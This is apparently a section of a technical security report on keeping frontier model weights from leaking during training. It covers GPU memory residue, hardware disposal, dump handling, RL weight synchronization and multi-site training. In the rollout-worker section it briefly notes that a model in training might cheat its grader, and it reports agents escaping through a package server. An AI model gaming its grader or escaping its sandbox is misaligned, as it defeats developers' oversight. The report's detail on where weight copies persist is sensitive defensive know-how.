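| AMD | Affected | An optional clearing mode, from May 2024 |
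| Imagination | Some devices affected, according to Google | A driver release in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Not affected, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak seen in testing | None needed |

NVIDIA's chips may have avoided this leak because researchers had found similar ones on them years earlier. AMD's fix matters most for training clusters because its Instinct accelerators are data-centre products. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that stops different processes from running on an accelerator at the same time and clears its registers between processes. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* explains that a small cleaning program run between processes also wipes local memory. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* prescribes the same kind of mode for a related flaw.

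AMD leaves this mode off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on. AMD expects it to slow machines where many programs share an accelerator. A frontier run normally gives each accelerator a single training process, so the slowdown should be small and there is little reason to leave the mode off. The fixes also arrived slowly, with AMD's update for separating virtual machines on the Instinct MI210 dated June 2025, 17 months after the disclosure.

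### Residue on reassigned accelerators

Similar flaws have continued to appear:

- In February 2025, AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* reported that Linux drivers did not always clear global memory, the large main memory where weights normally sit. A malicious program on the same accelerator could read what remained. AMD lists its Instinct accelerators as not affected, and version 6.10 of the Linux kernel contains the fix.
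- In August 2025, AMD (2025) disclosed a low-severity flaw that could expose leftover data from a driver in the chip's protected environment.
- In May 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed that firmware did not properly clean up registers shared between virtual machines. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine might reach them from another. This flaw did affect Instinct accelerators, including the MI300X, and the fixed driver dates from June 2025.

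None of these notices describes anyone stealing a model, but they give developers a reason to test whether memory is cleared instead of assuming that the driver does it. AMD appears most often in the list, which doesn't show that other vendors' chips clear memory more reliably, since much of NVIDIA's code is secret and harder for outsiders to check.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that a later tenant on shared hardware might read what remains in accelerator memory, but they don't recommend clearing it. A developer with its own cluster has no outside tenants, but it does run other projects there. Hosts leave the main run about eight times a day, and some will next be used for a researcher's small experiment. Each could still hold 62.5 GB of weights. Network partitions wouldn't help, because the data would already be on the machine.

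Gu and colleagues found that in NVIDIA's confidential computing, the driver can have a security processor on the chip erase memory pages when a program frees them. The processor can also reset the accelerator, deleting the session keys and wiping the memory before the host regains access to it. The driver can sign its erasure commands, so a hostile host can't alter them unnoticed. But the signals that coordinate the erasure aren't protected, so a host might be able to interfere with them. A full reset therefore seems safer before an accelerator changes jobs.

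Host memory needs the same care. In tests reported in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, the search found no marked strings after the program had ended. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the data was erased, because the memory regions they could examine were removed when the program ended, and the physical memory might still have held the data.

### Failed disks and accelerators

RAND cites several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them, and describes discarded storage as an easy, low-risk opportunity for an attacker. Failed disks are especially awkward because a disk that no longer responds can't erase itself, but its data may still be intact on the chips. A thief gets nothing useful if the disk held only encrypted data and never held the key, but the developer can't always be sure of that, so shredding failed disks is the sensible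 rule. Server makers commonly sell contracts that let customers keep failed disks instead of returning them.

The reason for destroying accelerators is different. Each one contains an identity key that a counterfeit device would need to pass attestation. An accelerator that has spent days in a crate should contain no weights, because its memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. RAND describes attackers who chill memory chips to preserve the data, but this requires someone beside the machine when it shuts down.

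Revoking the device is the easiest protection. Gu and colleagues explain that the usual attestation check uses an online NVIDIA service to verify that a device's certificates are still valid. A machine inside an enclave can't reach that service directly, so the developer's key service needs to keep its own list of retired devices and refuse to release keys to them.

Physical destruction also prevents a vendor's repair workshop from returning the same part with altered hardware. If the 75-day run has 600 failures, one in ten requires a new accelerator, and each accelerator costs $40,000, destroying the 60 old ones would cost at most $2.4 million in lost warranty replacements, less than 0.4% of the price of the cluster. That seems worth paying at SL5. Below SL4, revoking the device and shredding only the disks is probably enough. Destruction also prevents the vendor from studying why its parts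 failed, which might have prevented later failures.

### Controls that don't depend on finding every copy

Making stray copies unreadable is better than trying to find them all. A host can encrypt all its temporary disk space with a random key that it generates each time it starts and keeps only in memory. When the host loses power, every staging file and swapped page on the disk becomes unreadable, and stays so even if the disk later fails or leaves the building. Planned checkpoint files on the flash tier have to survive a restart, so they need keys from the key service instead.

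Diskless hosts load their operating system over the network into memory and have no local disk where data could be left behind. The developer gives up the local flash tier and some host memory, and still has to stop programs from writing stray files to shared storage.

Hosts have to be cleared both before and after a job. Clearing afterwards shortens the time that weights remain, but a host that crashes may never run the clean-up. Clearing beforehand removes weights left by a crash, provided that a trusted start-up program does it before any of the new job's code runs. The scheduler should hold back any host that fails to confirm both steps. This would slightly delay a crashed host's return to service, which matters little if the run has already moved to a spare.

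Host dumps should be off by default on every training machine. If engineers need them, a small program can encrypt each dump with a public key as it is written. The matching private key stays with the analysis team inside the enclave, so the host cannot decrypt the dump. The program has to receive the dump directly from memory, because encrypting a finished file would leave the readable version on the disk.

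Searches can find some of the copies that slip through. A common method measures a file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are:

$$H = -\sum_{b=0}^{255} p_b \log_2 p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of the file's bytes with value $b$. The result is at most 8 bits per byte. Encrypted data comes very close to 8, and English text is usually between 4 and 5. Weights stored as 16-bit numbers fall in between, because their last bits look random but their leading bits follow a pattern. A search tuned to find encrypted files could therefore miss raw weights, and the free space in a full dump may lower the dump's score further.

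File size is often a better clue. A 7.8 GB file on a host's temporary disk is suspicious if the job's records don't explain it. Searching by size will still flag legitimate datasets and encrypted checkpoints, and an intruder can evade it by splitting a file into small pieces. Searches are therefore useful for finding copies that colleagues forgot to delete, but much less useful against a careful thief.

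### Debugging without readable weights

Engineers may object that they need dumps to fix failures. A fault that recurs every few hours wastes far more computing time than storing a dump takes, and some faults appear only at full scale, so nobody can reproduce them on a test machine.

Debugging advice from the vLLM project suggests that much of the data in a dump is dispensable. *CUDA Core Dump* (2025) reports that host dumps contain little useful information and are hard to analyse, and it recommends accelerator dumps with settings that leave out the contents of memory. The project's guide to hung programs also uses such settings, and shows how to trace a fault to the source code from the resulting dump. These dumps are also much smaller and quicker to write. The advice comes from running models rather than training them, but a program that reads an invalid address or waits forever fails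 in much the same way in both.

Even a redacted dump may contain some weights, because the registers hold the values the accelerator was using when it failed. The amount is small compared with 7.8 GB, but enough of these dumps could use much of a 25 kbit/s outbound link. Redacted dumps should stay inside the enclave by default, and only a short report, such as the failing line of code, should leave.

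Some faults depend on the numbers themselves. For example, redaction would have hidden the fault that Meta's engineers traced to 32 damaged weights. In such cases, the developer can have the failed host write a full encrypted dump while a spare takes its place, then open the dump on a separate machine inside the enclave. That machine needs the vendor's debugging software, which the developer has to approve in advance. Approved scripts could find the first invalid number or compare a shard with its replica on another host, and return only a location and a few statistics.

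Scripts won't be enough for an unanticipated fault, because an engineer has to explore the data. NVIDIA's software can also stop an accelerator at an error and hold its memory intact until someone attaches a debugger, but that requires the kind of interactive session that Thiergart and colleagues ban. A developer could allow a supervised exception, with two people in a closed room using a machine with no outside connection, and delete the dump's key when they finish. Without such an exception, some engineers will probably copy a shard somewhere more convenient.

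## Sending updated weights to rollout workers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning spreads the weights over more machines than pretraining does, because some machines have to run the model while others train it. The model attempts problems that a program can grade, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. One round has four steps:

1. Rollout workers run the model and write attempts. In a coding task, the model issues a command, a container (an isolated software environment) runs it, and the model reads the output before it continues.
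2. A grader scores each finished attempt, for example by running a project's tests.
3. The trainers compute gradients from the scored attempts and update the weights.
4. The trainers send the new weights to the rollout workers. This step is weight synchronization.

Generating rollouts takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on faster synchronization, puts the share at over 70%. Poolside used two to three times as many accelerators to run the model as to train it, and sent out new weights after every second update.

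### Why old weights harm learning

While the trainers update the weights, the workers are still writing attempts with an earlier version, so the trainers learn partly from mistakes that the current model no longer makes. A common correction multiplies each token's effect on the update by the ratio

$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_\phi(\text{token})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current weights give the token and $\pi_\phi$ the probability under the weights that wrote it. As the two versions drift apart, some ratios become very large, and a few tokens dominate the update. Poolside limits the ratio to 5 and doesn't train on attempts more than ten updates old.

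Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much delay a run tolerates. GRPO is a training method that compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. They varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between synchronizations. On models with 1 and 3 billion weights, training stayed stable while the product $S\eta$ stayed below a roughly constant limit, so a run that synchronizes half as often has to halve its learning rate. Above the limit, scores improved for a while and then collapsed, and lowering the learning rate sometimes only postponed the collapse.

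Newer methods tolerate older attempts. The method in *GAC* (2026) reached 53.7% average accuracy on an 8-billion-weight model with attempts 16 updates old, against 53.8% with fresh ones. Standard GRPO collapsed when attempts were 32 updates old. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports about 46% for a 1.7-billion-weight model that synchronized only every 128 updates, compared with 39% for GRPO. If these results hold for much larger models, a developer could send weights out far less often. Faster transfers alone can't keep attempts fresh, because attempts also age while a worker writes them and while they wait for the trainers, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out.

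### Two layouts of one model

In the trillion-weight example, the trainers spread each copy of the model over 256 accelerators, partly to make room for gradients and activations. Rollout workers need neither gradients nor optimizer state, so the 2 TB of working weights fit on 16 B200 accelerators, or two hosts. Some developers run the model at one byte per weight instead of two, which reduces the weights to 1 TB, small enough for a single host.

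Inference software also joins, reorders and repacks the matrices to suit its own arithmetic. One worker's slice may combine parts of several trainers' shards, so the trainers can't simply copy their shards across. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Meta, describes a way to find out which weights go where. Its software numbers every weight in a dummy checkpoint, loads the checkpoint through each machine's normal loading program, and records where the numbers end up.

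### Moving the whole model

In the simplest method, the trainers write the working weights to a shared file system or object store, and each worker reads what it needs. This works between any two places but is slow. Jiang, Li and colleagues found that it took 87.5 minutes to transfer a trillion-weight model between two AWS regions.

A host-memory relay transfers weights without writing them to disk. The trainers copy the weights from their accelerators into host memory, and each rollout host fetches them over the network and passes each of its accelerators the slices it needs. Meta had an internal system of this kind, in which every rollout host assembled the complete model. Replacing it with WeightBridge made transfers 6 to 11 times faster.

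In a collective broadcast, the trainers gather each matrix on one accelerator, which sends it to all the rollout workers. All the weights pass through that accelerator's network connection, and the workers receive many weights they don't need.

Direct transfer removes this bottleneck by letting many trainers send at once over RDMA. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system used at the search company Perplexity. At the start of a run, a controller collects the layout of every accelerator and fixes a schedule of which trainer sends which weights to which worker. After an update, each trainer rebuilds its matrices from shards, converts them to the workers' format and precision, and writes them directly into the workers' accelerator memory.

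Sending a trillion-weight model from 256 training accelerators, at two bytes per weight, to 128 inference accelerators, at one byte per weight, took 1.2 to 1.3 seconds. Rebuilding the matrices took 0.52 seconds, and waiting for other trainers took 0.36. Earlier systems reportedly took 10 to 100 seconds for models of similar size. Jiang, Hsia and colleagues report that the method slows as the number of rollout copies grows, because the workers choose their sources without coordination and can overload a single trainer.

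WeightBridge, published in September 2026, plans the transfer for the whole cluster. The trainers together send out just one copy of the model, and the workers pass pieces on to one another. The transfer can't take less than

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{M}{B_T},\ \max_v \frac{M_v}{B_v}\right).$$

Here $M$ is the size of the model and $B_T$ is the trainers' combined outgoing bandwidth. $M_v$ is the amount of data that rollout host $v$ needs, and $B_v$ is its incoming bandwidth.

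The largest test used a 2.05 TB model, 32 training hosts and eight rollout copies of the model, each spread across four hosts. Every rollout host needs about 0.5 TB and can receive 400 GB/s, so the transfer takes at least about 1.3 seconds. WeightBridge stalled the accelerators for about twice that long on average. The stalls were 5.4 and 16.6 times shorter than with the two methods built into the software it replaced. The paper's headline 42-fold gain comes from a model with 16 billion weights. WeightBridge requires the training and rollout workers to use the same precision and the set of workers to stay fixed, and it can't yet recover when a worker fails.

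| Method | Readable copies during a transfer, besides the trainers' and workers' own |
|---|---|
| Shared storage | A complete file, unless the trainers encrypt it, which lasts until someone deletes it |
| Host-memory relay | Trainers' shards in host memory, and up to the complete model in each rollout host |
| Collective broadcast | The complete model, one piece at a time, on a single training accelerator |
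| Direct transfer | Rebuilt matrices on the trainers, and small buffers on the workers |

Direct transfer leaves the fewest copies of the weights behind, and it doesn't seem to sacrifice speed on a fast network. WeightBridge can also stage the weights in host memory on both sides so that computation continues during the transfer. With a 30-billion-weight model, staging raised the average stall from 0.14 to 0.61 seconds because of extra copying between host and accelerator.

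Encrypted transfers also take little time. Confidential computing on Blackwell accelerators forces network traffic through the host at about 10 GB/s per accelerator. At that rate, each of the 16 accelerators in a rollout copy receives its 125 GB in 12.5 seconds, which is about 2% of the time if the weights change every ten minutes.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Most working weights don't change in any one update. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, has only 128 steps between one power of two and the next, so a weight near 0.1 moves in steps of about 0.0005. A typical learning rate in reinforcement learning is 0.000003, and Adam usually changes a weight by about that much per update. A weight in the middle of its rounding range would need about 80 updates in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed. The four-byte master copy is precise enough to record these small changes,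 so nearly all of its values change in every update.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found that about 0.6% of the 16-bit values changed per synchronization in a 30-billion-weight model, across five training set-ups. Their software sends only the changed values and their positions. A value takes two bytes and a position four. If a share $c$ of the weights changes, the data shrinks by a factor of

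$$\frac{2}{c\,(2+4)} = \frac{1}{3c},$$

which is 54 for $c$ = 0.62%. Storing the gaps between positions takes two bytes instead of four, and compression cuts the values to about 1.2 bytes, which raises the factor to about 100. For models with 8 to 671 billion weights, Hu and colleagues report savings of 32 to 54 times before compression and 60 to 101 times after it.

They measured transfer times on 128 H100 accelerators, half training a model with 106 billion weights and half running it. Without RDMA, synchronization time fell from 45.6 seconds to 2.3 seconds, even without the extra compression. They project that for 671 billion weights it would fall from nearly five minutes to about ten seconds. The workers ended up with exactly the same bits as after a full transfer.

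*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) applied the same idea over the public internet. Its system, PULSE, sent updates to a 7-billion-weight model to rollout machines around the world in patches of about 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for a full copy. PULSE relies on a low learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 0.000005, so reinforcement learning tends to stay in the range where the method works.

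Sending only the changed values saves little with LoRA, a technique that freezes the model and trains small add-on matrices called adapters. In a test in *Train High, Ship Low* (2026), 61% of an adapter's values changed per update, and sending only the changes saved 16%. The full adapter was only 139.5 MB, and the paper's own method reduced each update to 2.3 MB.

To identify which weights changed, the trainers must compare them with the previous version. The NeMo-DCR system keeps a reference copy, slightly larger than the working weights, in the trainers' host memory. This copy is another complete model that a hostile host could read. Hu and colleagues' software compares the values during the update and immediately discards the old ones, which seems better for secrecy.

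A stolen patch contains only about 1% of the weights, but a thief who has the previous version can use it to produce the current one. Patches therefore need as much protection as full copies.

### Whether the updates fit through a narrow exit

Suppose the example model gets new weights every ten minutes. Each site with rollout workers then receives 144 updates of 2 TB, or 288 TB a day. Shrinking each update a hundredfold, to a 20 GB patch, leaves about 2.9 TB a day. A cap of 100 GB a year, the 5% limit from RAND's example, allows 0.27 GB a day, so daily traffic would still be about 10,000 times over the limit. At that rate, sending a single patch would take 73 days.

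Synchronizing every 128 updates, or about once in 21 hours, would cut the full flow to 2.25 TB a day. If patches then reduced that by a factor of 100, the flow would still be 22.5 GB a day, about 80 times the cap. This estimate is optimistic because more weights change over 128 updates than over one.

Adapters come closest to staying under the cap. Patches of 2.3 MB every ten minutes add up to 0.33 GB a day, which is slightly over it, although an adapter for a trillion-weight model would presumably be larger. The workers would still need all 2 TB of the model's weights, because an adapter is useless without the model it modifies.

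Weight synchronization can't run over an outbound connection slow enough to protect the weights. The developer has to either put the rollout workers inside the enclave or protect the connection to them in some other way.

### Rollout workers as complete copies

Suppose rollout workers use two-thirds of the example cluster's 16,384 accelerators, as in Poolside's lower ratio. With 16 accelerators per copy, the workers hold about 680 complete copies of the model, each on two hosts. The trainers hold about 21 copies, each on 32 hosts. As with evaluation jobs, an attacker can get the whole model from two hosts, or from one if the workers use one byte per weight.

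Rollout hosts also run more varied software. An inference engine schedules requests, manages caches and parses the model's output for tool calls. Poolside's engine is built on vLLM and also handles evaluations and customer traffic, with a proxy and a control program that can start new deployments in seconds. Poolside found that open-source code for parsing tool calls failed when several tokens arrived together, and sent vLLM a fix. These bugs affected function rather than security, but a security hole in code that processes whatever a model writes would be serious, especially on a machine that holds the weights.

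This software also changes quickly. In one experiment, a coding agent added WeightBridge to an existing training framework in under half an hour of work. Approving and signing enclave software would take far longer.

The tools are riskier still, because they run code written by strangers and commands chosen by a model that is still learning and might try to cheat the grader. Poolside gives every attempt at a coding task its own container. Several thousand containers run at any moment, with projects drawn from about a million public repositories. Some need internet access. Poolside had to modify the test environments for its evaluations partly because graders ran into download limits at outside package registries. Agents can escape through such a connection, as OpenAI's agents did through a package server in May 2026.

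These containers should never share a host with the weights. *AcceRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that separating them need not slow training. In its system for robot-control models, the machines that run the simulated environments hold no weights. They send observations to separate inference machines, which return the robot's next action. Lu and colleagues separated them to keep accelerators from waiting for slow simulators, and the system's throughput was 2.4 times that of leading synchronous systems.

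### Where to draw the boundary

If trainers and rollout workers share one enclave, only text has to leave it to reach the tools. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would put the tools in the surrounding SL5 Network, because only signed software may run inside the enclave and nobody can sign code that a model has just written. Commands sent to the tools then count toward the outbound cap.

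A 25 kbit/s cap on outgoing traffic could be too low even for text. Suppose each update needs 4,000 attempts, and each attempt sends 40 KB of commands and code to its container, while the model's private reasoning stays inside. The attempts would send 23 GB a day, or about 2.1 Mbit/s, which is 85 times the cap. The cap would leave room for about 48 attempts per update, or about 500 with compression as strong as Rinberg and colleagues achieved on chat text. If a developer raised the cap to fit all 4,000, a full copy of the weights could leave in 87 days, or a 200 GB version in nine.

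A better arrangement might be a sandbox zone, a separate group of ordinary servers inside the enclave's physical boundary. These servers would run the containers but hold no weights or keys, and a gateway would pass only text between them and the rollout workers. Anything smuggled into the zone would still have to pass through the enclave's exit to get out. The developer would build the containers' software outside and bring it in over the one-way link. Strictly, this breaks the rule about signed code, but that rule is mainly meant to protect machines that handle weights.

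The servers would be cheap. Poolside gives most evaluation containers two processor cores and 8 GB of memory, so 4,000 containers need about 63 servers with 128 cores each. The main loss is training on tasks that need the live internet, though saved copies of websites and packages can replace some of it.

A second enclave for the rollout workers makes sense if one site lacks the power for both training and rollouts. The connection between the sites has to carry a 20 GB patch every ten minutes, and at that speed it could carry the whole model in under 17 hours. A bandwidth limit therefore gives staff some time to respond to an alarm but can't prevent theft. Protection depends on encrypting the data from accelerator to accelerator, with keys that only attested devices receive. The second site needs the same guards, staff and approved software as the first, and its own cap on outgoing data.

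Running workers outside any enclave is the cheapest option, and at least one company has done it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model with rollout workers that its partner Fireworks AI ran in the United States and Europe. At every step, the trainers uploaded the weight changes to a shared storage bucket, and each rollout cluster rebuilt the model from the chain of changes without connecting to the training cluster.

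This arrangement would be hard to defend for a model that needs SL4 protection, because the partner's staff and the administrators of the storage and of every cluster may be able to reach a full copy of the weights. Encrypting the weights before upload would prevent the storage company from reading them. Confidential computing on the workers could remove much of the partner's access, and it reduced performance by a few per cent in Asad and Grunseid's inference tests. An outbound cap would not help.

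| Placement | Data leaving the trainers' enclave each day | Who might reach a full copy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers, workers and tools inside | Logs and other small results | Intruders and insiders at one site | Few tasks with live internet access |
| Trainers and workers inside, tools in the surrounding network | About 23 GB of text | The same people, with a much wider exit | Far fewer attempts, or a weaker cap |
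| Workers in a second enclave | 2.9 TB in patches, 288 TB in full copies | Intruders and insiders at either site | A second highly secure site |
| Workers outside | The same | Also the partner, and the storage company if the files aren't encrypted | Little money, but no protection from a cap |

### Authenticating updates and removing old versions

Someone who can alter an update can influence the final model without touching the trainers, because the trainers learn from the attempts that the altered rollout workers write. Miahi and Belilovsky verify a checksum on every transfer, which catches accidental damage. An attacker who changes a patch can usually compute a new checksum, so workers should require an authentication tag like those on encrypted checkpoints. The tag should cover the run, the new version number and the version that the patch builds on.

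fabric-lib writes weights directly into the workers' memory without notifying them, so their software can't check the data before it arrives. The trainers could instead write into a small buffer, and the worker's accelerator would verify each chunk before installing it. WeightBridge already sends the model in rounds because a trillion-weight model left less than 5 GB free for buffers on each H100. The workers should accept writes only from attested trainers, and the trainers should send only to a fixed list of attested workers. A service that supplies weights to any worker that requests them would make it easier to add and replace machines, but a thief could also use it to get the weights.

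An interrupted patch can leave a worker with a mixture of two versions of the weights. NeMo-DCR then resends all the changed values, and the run moves to the new version only after every current worker has confirmed it. The workers could also hash their weights and compare the results with the trainers' hashes, much as Poolside compares its training replicas. Both sides would first have to put the weights in the same format and precision.

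Old versions build up in several places, including shared storage. A worker that joins late needs a full copy and every patch since, so the system tends to keep both. At 144 patches a day, the example run would add 2.9 TB daily. Anyone who could read this whole chain could rebuild every version. The developer can write a new full copy every few hours, encrypt each stretch of the chain with its own key, and destroy the old key once all the workers have moved past that stretch.

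Rollout workers need to be cleared whenever they switch tasks. Jiang, Li and colleagues mention that developers can use idle customer-serving accelerators for rollouts, which saves money but means the same machines alternate between running a secret model and serving public traffic. In the example, a rollout host holds 1 TB of weights, half the model, while a training host holds 62.5 GB. Two rollout hosts that return to public service without a reset could together expose the whole model.

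## Training one model across several sites

A second site that only runs rollout workers receives weights and sends back text. Some developers go further and train the same model at several sites, each of which must send its updates to the others throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard nearly rules this out, but developers have strong reasons to do it.

### Why one site may not be enough

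The main reason to train one model across several sites is electricity. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company has used dedicated fibre to connect its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire puts about 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that some of the cables are new and that the company repurposed others it had acquired years ago. Microsoft doesn't name a model trained across both sites, and the network also helps it place separate jobs wherever there is room.

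The cloud company WhiteFiber now rents out two data centres 83 km apart that it presents as one cluster, according to Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). Twelve strands of dark fibre, which is existing cable that a customer lights with its own equipment, connect the sites. Lagonsin cites limits on power, land and permits for new single-site campuses. WEKA, which supplies the storage, puts the link's capacity at 136 Tbit/s and the round trip at 0.9 milliseconds in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026).

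Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres in 2023 and gave space and power as reasons in a statement quoted by Data Center Dynamics. OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to Lockwood's page on multi-cluster training.

A developer may also have enough chips in total but not enough in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested this case at Google with a model of 2 billion weights. The test started with four groups of accelerators and simulated adding up to 12 more whenever distant machines were idle. Training with Decoupled DiLoCo took 62% of the usual time, while ordinary training with the same extra machines took 80%.

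The third reason is disaster recovery. If both sites train all the time, the run can survive the loss of either. WEKA advertises this as different from keeping a spare site for emergencies.

Meta has kept its largest cluster on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs spread over several buildings and linked by miles of fibre. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs. A campus like this needs about a gigawatt of power in one location. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that power and cooling limits are pushing the industry towards links between regions.

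### What crosses the link at every step

Suppose the trillion-weight run is split evenly between two sites, with 32 complete working copies of the model at each. In fully synchronous training, each site sums its own gradients and then combines them with the other site's. This requires sending 2 TB in each direction per step, or 1.6 Tbit/s on average with ten-second steps. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives a similar figure of 1.34 TB per step for a model with 671 billion weights.

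WhiteFiber's link could carry 2 TB in a fraction of a second. Distance is a bigger problem for other traffic in a run. Light in fibre takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles between Wisconsin and Atlanta. A model like DeepSeek-V3 needs 232 exchanges between its experts for each microbatch, so splitting the experts between those sites would add at least 1.3 seconds per microbatch. Google therefore split the model only within each group of closely connected chips and used data parallelism between groups, according to its Gemini report, which HackerNoon reposted.

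Weights also cross the link if the sharded optimizer spans both sites, because each site then updates half of the weights and sends the results to the other. The total is still 2 TB each way, but half of it is now new weights. Each site can instead keep a complete optimizer state, which takes about 1.5 GB per accelerator in the example rather than 0.73 GB. Only gradients then cross the link, and each site can continue alone. That seems well worth the extra memory, although the gradients still need encryption.

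### Training separately and merging the results

Local-update methods let the sites train on their own for a while and then combine what they have learned. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It adapts an older method from federated learning. Let $M$ be the number of sites and $H$ the number of steps between exchanges. One round works as follows:

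1. All sites start with the same weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and different training data.
2. Each site takes $H$ ordinary steps with AdamW. It keeps its own running averages, which it never sends to the others.
3. Site $m$ now has weights $\theta_m$ and computes its total change, $\Delta_m = \theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m$.
4. The sites average their changes:
$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_m$$
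5. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats $\Delta$ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Every site starts the next round from the result.

If the outer optimizer only subtracts $\Delta$, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the changes from previous rounds into the current one.

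The sites exchange data once every $H$ steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of $H$. With $H = 30$, the example run sends 2 TB every five minutes, an average of 53 Gbit/s instead of 1.6 Tbit/s. Peak traffic doesn't fall, because the sites still send the whole 2 TB at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers the peak by splitting the model into fragments and sending them at different steps.

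In Google's latest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, sites also don't have to wait for one another. Separate servers without accelerators collect fragments from whichever sites are ready, merge them and send back the results. In simulations with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight groups of accelerators spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

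This design has drawbacks for a defender. The merging servers hold a complete, current copy of the model in ordinary memory, and each site copies its weights to host memory after every step. The sites send pieces of the weights themselves, not just changes. Each piece crosses the link once every 24 steps, so anyone who could read the traffic for four minutes would have the whole model, without needing an old copy.

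### How long sites can train apart

While the sites train separately, their models diverge, and the average of two very different models may be worse than either. The longest interval between averaging steps that still gives good results therefore determines how much communication a developer can avoid.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of different sizes, with replicas exchanging weight changes every 30 steps. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher for a model with 35 million weights but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two replicas, its loss on the 2.4-billion-weight model was slightly lower than ordinary training's. Charles and colleagues predicted from this trend that DiLoCo would beat ordinary training on larger models, and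 confirmed it on models with 4 and 10 billion weights.

*LACCO* (2026), which introduces a variant of DiLoCo, has the clearest test of how the interval between synchronizations affects loss. With four workers training a model of 134 million weights, DiLoCo's loss was about 2.96 when they synchronized every 10 to 30 steps, and rose to 2.98 at 45 steps and 3.02 at 75.

The largest run is Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion weights on machines that volunteers connected over the internet. The participants exchanged changes every 30 steps and compressed them first. They kept the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 and sent each as a 2-bit value and a 12-bit position. Relative to 32 bits for every weight, this shrinks the data by a factor of

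$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times 14} \approx 146.$$

Each participant kept track of what it had left out and added it to later rounds.

| Test | Steps between exchanges | Weights in the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 2023 | About 500 | At most 1.1 billion | As good as ordinary training, with eight workers |
| Charles and colleagues | 30 | 2.4 billion | Loss 0.1% lower with two replicas, 1.1% higher with eight |
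| *LACCO* | 5 to 75 | 134 million | DiLoCo's loss about 2% higher at 75 steps than at its best |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues | 24 | 5 billion | 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 500 | 8 billion | Training still progressed, with traffic cut from over 10 TB to about 100 GB |
| Lidin and colleagues | 30 | 72 billion | Close to centrally trained models of similar size |

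The Covenant model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% to LLaMA's 84.3%. The result is impressive but hard to interpret exactly because the two models used different training data and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. Most other comparisons measure loss, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that researchers have studied quality after fine-tuning much less.

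The evidence supports exchanges every 24 to 30 steps with little or no loss of quality. The evidence for exchanges every 500 steps is much thinner, because the 2023 result comes from small models and Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether a bandwidth limit could stop training, not how good the final model was.

Compression as strong as Covenant's would shrink each exchange in the trillion-weight example to about 27 GB. This makes a slow link practical, but an eavesdropper with an old copy of the model could still work out the new one from the traffic. Every Covenant participant did so using only the old model and the exchanged changes, without anybody's Adam averages.

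### The single-facility rule

Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to a single facility, so a developer that trains at several sites needs several enclaves and may not connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by a courier. The ban on direct connections would also apply to trainers in one enclave and rollout workers in another.

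A campus with several buildings may still count as one facility. Even when enclave traffic between buildings is encrypted, the draft standard requires a protected distribution system for it, meaning cables that are hard to reach without someone noticing. Guarding cables this way is expensive but possible across a campus like Meta's, and much less plausible along 83 km of rented fibre.

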